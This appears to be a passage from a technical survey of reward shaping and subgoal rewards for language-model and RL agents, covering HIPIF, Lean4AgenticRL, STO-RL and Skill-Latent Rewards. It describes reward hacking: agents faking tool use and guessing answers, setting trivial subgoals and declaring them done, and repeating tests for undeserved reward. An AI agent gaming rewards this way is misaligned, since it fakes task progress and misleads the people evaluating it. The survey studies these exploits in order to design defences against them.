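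Rewards for using tools can go wrong in a similar way. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes agents that call a search tool as required but then guess the answer from prior beliefs. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) calls this tool-call hacking. In *OpenReward* (2025), an agent that evaluates long answers gets a reward for using tools only if its final judgement is correct. The agent searched too much when tool use was rewarded without this condition, and too little when only the final judgement was rewarded. Under the condition, pointless searching in a failed attempt earns nothing, but the agent also gets no guidance until it succeeds.

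The evidence that milestone rewards distract language-model agents is thin. It consists mainly of one count without a comparison group, one test of different weights, and reports of excessive or pretended tool use.

### Penalizing only clear mistakes

*HIPIF* (Diao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) does not reward subgoals. Its agent works in text, carrying out science experiments and household tasks such as finding two rolls of toilet paper and putting them in the toilet. A single language model chooses each subgoal, decides when it is complete and picks the actions. After each subgoal is completed, the program replaces the detailed record of its steps with a short summary so that the model doesn't lose track of a long history.

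A bonus for completed subgoals would be easy to exploit here, since the model could set itself trivial subgoals and declare them done. Diao and colleagues give the risk of reward hacking as one reason for penalizing only steps that are clearly wrong. Success earns 10 and failure earns 0. The agent loses 0.1 in each of these cases:

- The subgoal names no object or place that is present.
- A subgoal in a successful attempt ends with a message such as "Nothing happens".
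- The same action produces the same observation for the third time within one subgoal.
- The model's output lacks the required format.

Each step's score is the final reward for the attempt plus any penalties for that step. The penalties are too small to bring a step in a successful attempt below one in a failed attempt. A step with all four penalties still scores 9.6 if the attempt succeeds, and no step in a failed attempt scores above 0.

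Penalties can still dominate when every attempt in a group fails. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each step's score, then divides by the group's standard deviation. If one step in ten gets a single penalty of −0.1, the average is −0.01 and the standard deviation is 0.03. A penalized step then counts as −3 and every other step as +0.33. The model learns to repeat any step that avoided a penalty, whether or not it helped with the task.

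The table shows success rates, in percent, for a model with 3 billion parameters on three benchmarks:

| | ALFWorld | VirtualHome | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 96.1 | 63.3 | 64.8 |
| Without the penalties | 90.3 | 57.9 | 57.0 |
| Without subgoals and summaries | 73.9 | 46.9 | 43.1 |

In a model with 7 billion parameters, the penalties added 7.8, 6.0 and 2.3 points. In the smaller model, the subgoals and summaries appear to have mattered more than the penalties. The 73.9 figure is doubtful because the paper lists identical ALFWorld scores for two other methods, including the scores for each type of task. Doubling the penalty to 0.2 helped early in training but made later results less stable.

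*Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) rewards its agent for working in a sensible way, such as fixing a program and testing it again, and uses penalties to protect this reward from exploitation. A language model helps judge the agent's work, but the agent could get undeserved reward by running the same test several times. A separate program therefore subtracts 1 for repeated or empty commands. This program never adds reward, so the agent can't gain any by exploiting it.

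### Language models that write subgoals for other learners

A language model can also write subgoals for a separate learner that can't read them. In *STO-RL*, Gu, Pan and colleagues (2026) give GPT-5 a description of a maze, and GPT-5 divides the route into ordered stages and assigns every cell to one of them. A program uses these stages to add shaping rewards to recorded attempts at the maze. The learner then trains only on these recordings, an approach called offline reinforcement learning.

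The potential depends on the number of steps taken so far, $t$, the time limit $T$ and the stage number $k$:

$$\Phi = -\frac{t}{T} \cdot \frac{1}{k}$$

Suppose the limit is 100 steps, the discount factor is 0.99, and the agent has spent 20 steps in stage 1. The agent gets a reward of about 0.096 if its next move takes it to stage 2, and loses about 0.008 if it stays in stage 1.

Gu and colleagues state that this shaping preserves the best policy. Their formula includes the discount factor correctly but doesn't fully meet the theorem's conditions. One problem is that the potential depends on time, while the agent's state in two of the test mazes contains only position and velocity. A time-dependent potential still cancels along any single path, but the learner can't distinguish an early visit to a place from a late one, so it averages rewards from different times, and these may not cancel.

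The other problem is that the potential isn't zero when the episode ends. With three stages, an agent that runs out of time in stage 1 ends with a discounted potential of $-0.99^{100} = -0.366$, while one that runs out in stage 3 ends with −0.122. If the learner treats the time limit as a true ending, the agent gains 0.244 by failing in stage 3 rather than stage 1.

Shaping with milestone rewards can change which policy is best. Suppose one policy always runs out of time in stage 3. Another reaches the goal in 20 steps with probability $p$ and otherwise runs out of time in stage 1. By task reward alone, the second policy is better for any $p$ above zero. With the shaping, it is better only if $p$ is above about 21%.

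The experiments showed no obvious harm of this kind. In two small grids, every method found the shortest route, but STO-RL needed less training. The two mazes with continuous movement were harder. In the U-shaped one, STO-RL succeeded in 68% of trials, compared with 24% for the same learner without shaping. In the larger one, it succeeded in 55%, compared with 17%.

An agent that imitated the recordings using the same subgoals, without a shaping reward, did slightly better in the larger maze, at 58%, but reached only 21% in the U-shaped one. STO-RL still worked fairly well when other language models wrote the stages, even though some included a dead end.

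Shoaeinaeini and Harrison (2026), in *Skill-Latent Rewards*, have a language model write the reward function as well as the subgoals. For MiniGrid's DoorKey task, the program trained an agent with each of several lists of subgoals. The shortest list (pick up the key, open the door, reach the goal) worked best. A longer list with separate subgoals for walking to the key and to the door did worse.

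A vision model identifies the current subgoal from the screen. It learns from labels based on the game's internal record of the key and door, so the method still needs some of the task knowledge that h-DQN got from its object detector. The language model's reward function then describes each step in terms of the current subgoal. A second network uses these descriptions to predict the total reward for the attempt, and the agent's reward is the change in that prediction from one step to the next.

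Without discounting, these changes in the prediction cancel as in potential-based shaping, so an agent gains nothing by going back and forth unless doing so raises the last prediction. But the predicted total comes from the language model's reward function instead of the game's. If that function gives credit for the key and the door, an agent may keep the credit without reaching the goal.

In DoorKey, the agent learned faster and more consistently over four runs than agents trained on the task reward alone or with three other methods of redistributing reward. One of those three methods used a language model's reward function without the current subgoal, which suggests that the subgoal helped. The agent trained on the task reward alone learned slowly, but its final return was sometimes about 5% higher.

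In a longer task with two locked doors, the new method again did best. The three competing methods of redistributing reward broke down numerically in at least two of their three runs. The fairest comparison is therefore with task reward alone, which also trained successfully every time but learned much more slowly.
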